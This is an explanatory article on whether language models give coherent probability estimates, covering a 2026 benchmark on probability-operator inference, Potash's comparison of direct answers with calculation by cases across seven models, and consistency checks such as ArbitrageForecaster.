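*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on inferences such as the one from "Savir must be at the party" to "it is probable that Savir will be at the party". It asked each question in opposite forms, such as "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?", so a model that always preferred one answer would get one of the forms wrong. The paper found a bias towards one answer, but it tested the models with step-by-step reasoning turned off where the models allowed it.

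### One question answered in two ways

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models with reasoning switched on. For any Z, a statement X is equivalent to "(X and Z), or (X and not Z)", so P(X) must equal P(Z)·P(X given Z) + P(not Z)·P(X given not Z). Potash asked each model for P(X) directly, then asked in separate conversations for the probabilities needed to calculate it with this formula.

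In one item, three sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. One source, a newspaper, may be careful or careless, and the correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it isn't. Weighting the two cases gives 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, and a coherent model should give the same number when asked directly for the probability of closure.

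The main comparison used 90 such items. Potash measured the gap between the two answers in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50 per cent. He also worded some items in three ways, such as "What is the probability that…?" and "How likely is it that…?", so he could separate the part of the gap that stayed the same from the part that changed with the wording.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Variation between wordings | Error of direct answer |
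|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

(The persistent part is a root-mean-square over fewer items, so a few large gaps can make it bigger than the average gap.)

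For the two most consistent models, the direct answer and the calculation by cases differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Gemini's gap often stayed the same across wordings, so asking again would not remove it. Potash asked each wording only once, so some of the variation between wordings may be randomness that would also appear if the same question were repeated.

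The gaps were close to zero when the synthetic items included every number, and largest for claims that joined several parts with "and", especially when words such as "usually" replaced the numbers. On those claims, Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its calculations by cases, which is consistent with overestimating the probability of conjunctions, as people do, while Gemini's tended to be lower. Zhu and Griffiths found in 2024 that language models deviated from probability theory in systematic, human-like ways, and linked this to the Bayesian sampler. Haiku and Gemini erred in opposite directions, which shows that current models don't all share one human-like bias.

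Longer reasoning had no detectable effect on consistency. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. The gap between a model's estimates for two wordings of a question was neither larger nor smaller when one wording led the model to reason for longer.

### Consistency and accuracy

Researchers can check whether forecasts are consistent with each other before the outcomes needed to score their accuracy are known. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed such checks in 2023 for tasks where the correct answer is unknown. The usefulness of these checks depends on whether inconsistent answers are also less accurate.

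Within each of Potash's seven models, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when the gap between the two answers was larger, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Where the gap was above 0.5, the average error was between 2.2 and 4.8 times as large as where it was at most 0.1. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, because if two answers to the same question are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. A large gap is therefore a useful warning of error even when nobody knows the correct answer.

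A small gap is weaker evidence of accuracy. A model that assigned 1/3 to every label and 2/3 to every negation would pass all of Li and colleagues' checks regardless of the items' content. In Potash's results, DeepSeek's direct answers were about as accurate as Opus's, although its inconsistencies were more persistent.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes ArbitrageForecaster, a program that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers so that they agree and a bookmaker could no longer profit from them. For example, if a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, the program changes them to about 0.55 and 0.45.

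Even this doesn't guarantee agreement, because the program's answers still depend on wording. For a question about P, it compares the model's answers for P and "not P", while for a question about "not P", it compares those for "not P" and "not not P". If the model treats "not not P" differently from P, the two adjusted answers can still disagree. According to the paper, the method should work especially well for negation, since a double negation usually reads much like the original sentence. The paper also proves a consistency result for a version that repeats the adjustment.

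Agreement also doesn't make a particular answer more accurate. Replacing the direct answers to Potash's items with the calculation by cases makes the two agree by definition, but the replacement was closer to the truth only 39 to 49 per cent of the time, depending on the model. It reduced the average error for Gemini, GPT and Grok by at most 0.07 and increased it for the other four models, including Haiku, whose error rose from 0.50 to 0.64.

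When the gap was large, which answer was closer to the truth depended on the model. Gemini's calculation by cases was closer 64 per cent of the time, but Haiku's only 28 per cent. A large gap means that at least one answer is wrong, but deciding which to keep takes other evidence, such as the model's record on similar questions.
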